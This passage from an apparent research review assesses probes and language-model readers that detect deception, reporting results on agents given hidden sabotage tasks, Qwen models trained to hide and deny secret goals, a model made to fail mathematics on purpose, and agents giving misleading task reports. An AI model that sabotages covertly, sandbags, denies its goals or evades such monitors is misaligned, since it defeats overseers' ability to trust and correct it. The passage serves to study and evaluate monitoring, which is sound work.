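The most favourable results come from *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, October 2026), which avoids some of the labelling problems by not trying to label intentions. Its probes detect "knowing falsehoods", statements that the model believes to be false. In most of the training data, the conversation itself provides evidence of that belief. For example, a model gives a wrong answer although the right one appeared earlier, and then claims to have answered accurately. The researchers collected 163,016 such conversations, half of them honest, and estimate that 0.74% of the labels are wrong.

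The probes were tested on AI agents that had a harmless main task and, in some runs, instructions to carry out a hidden side task. Each step was followed by a question, such as whether the agent had done anything the user hadn't asked for. The score was the difference between the probe's outputs for the answers "No" and "Yes".

| Test | Best probe, AUROC | Best language-model reader, AUROC |
|---|---|---|
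| SHADE-Arena | 0.987 | 0.977 |
| BashArena | 0.980 | 0.976 |

The readers saw the agent's actions but not its reasoning. The gap in AUROC was small, but the gap in detection at a strict threshold was much larger. At a 1% false alarm rate, the best probe on the largest Qwen model caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the sabotage steps than Kimi K3, a large open model used as a reader. The comparison leaves out some strong commercial readers, whose providers blocked many of the requests. Hollinsworth and colleagues also set the thresholds on the same harmless steps they used for evaluation, so the false alarm rate on new data could be higher.

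Here too, the agents deceived because someone had told them to. But the steps before the sabotage began counted as harmless, even though the agent already had its secret instructions, so a probe that detected only the instructions would have raised false alarms there. This partly answers Kumar's objection, though the probes may still be recognising the record of suspicious actions.

A test with hidden goals removes that clue. Researchers trained eight versions of a Qwen model to pursue a secret goal, such as making up citations, and to deny it when asked. The task was to distinguish a model's false denials of its own goal from true denials of goals it didn't have. The probes reached AUROCs of 0.904 to 0.997 for five of the models, 0.81 and 0.83 for two others, and 0.63 for the last. Alan Cooney and others, who created seven of these models, had earlier found probes ineffective on them.

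Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested a simpler method. They asked each model whether it had answered truthfully and compared the probabilities it gave to "Yes" and "No". This did as well as the probe, with a median AUROC of 0.913 compared with 0.908. The activations clearly carry information about the false denials, but the probe detected them no better than the model's own output probabilities did.

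### A ranking or a claim about the model

A company that uses a probe to find requests for cyberattacks needs only a useful ranking of those requests. Whether a request is harmful doesn't depend on the model's state, so the company can judge the probe by its missed attacks, false alarms and cost. A deception monitor can sometimes be judged the same way. In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) had nine language models carry out everyday tasks, such as returning a purchase, under pressures such as a limit on how often the model could look things up. A language model then checked whether the agents' reports matched the record of what had happened. In a preliminary experiment, the researchers ran transcripts through another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and trained probes for misleading reports on that model's activations. These probes can't have measured the internal state of the agent that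 made a false claim, but they could still help someone decide which transcripts to check.

Claiming that a model knows its answer is false requires more evidence. The probe should distinguish lies from honest statements with the same wording, even when the prompt contains no instruction to lie. Success on the training labels isn't enough, because two labels can coincide in the training data, as in Jayabahu's game with the secret bit. Beating an untrained network isn't enough either, because an untrained network doesn't recognise instructions to lie.

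Even with a careful test, it can be unclear whether the probe or the label is wrong. One of the models with hidden goals promoted a fictional company to business customers but behaved normally with users of a free version. The probe caught 94% of the model's denials of this goal to business customers, at a false alarm rate of 2%, but only 2% of its denials to free users. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model doesn't believe it has the goal when it talks to free users, so those denials aren't lies.

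They give a similar explanation for the model with an AUROC of 0.63, which was meant to fail deliberately at mathematics. In support, they found that the AUROC rose to 0.93 when the conversation included an example of the hidden behaviour. Without such independent evidence, one could excuse any missed lie by saying that the model believed it.
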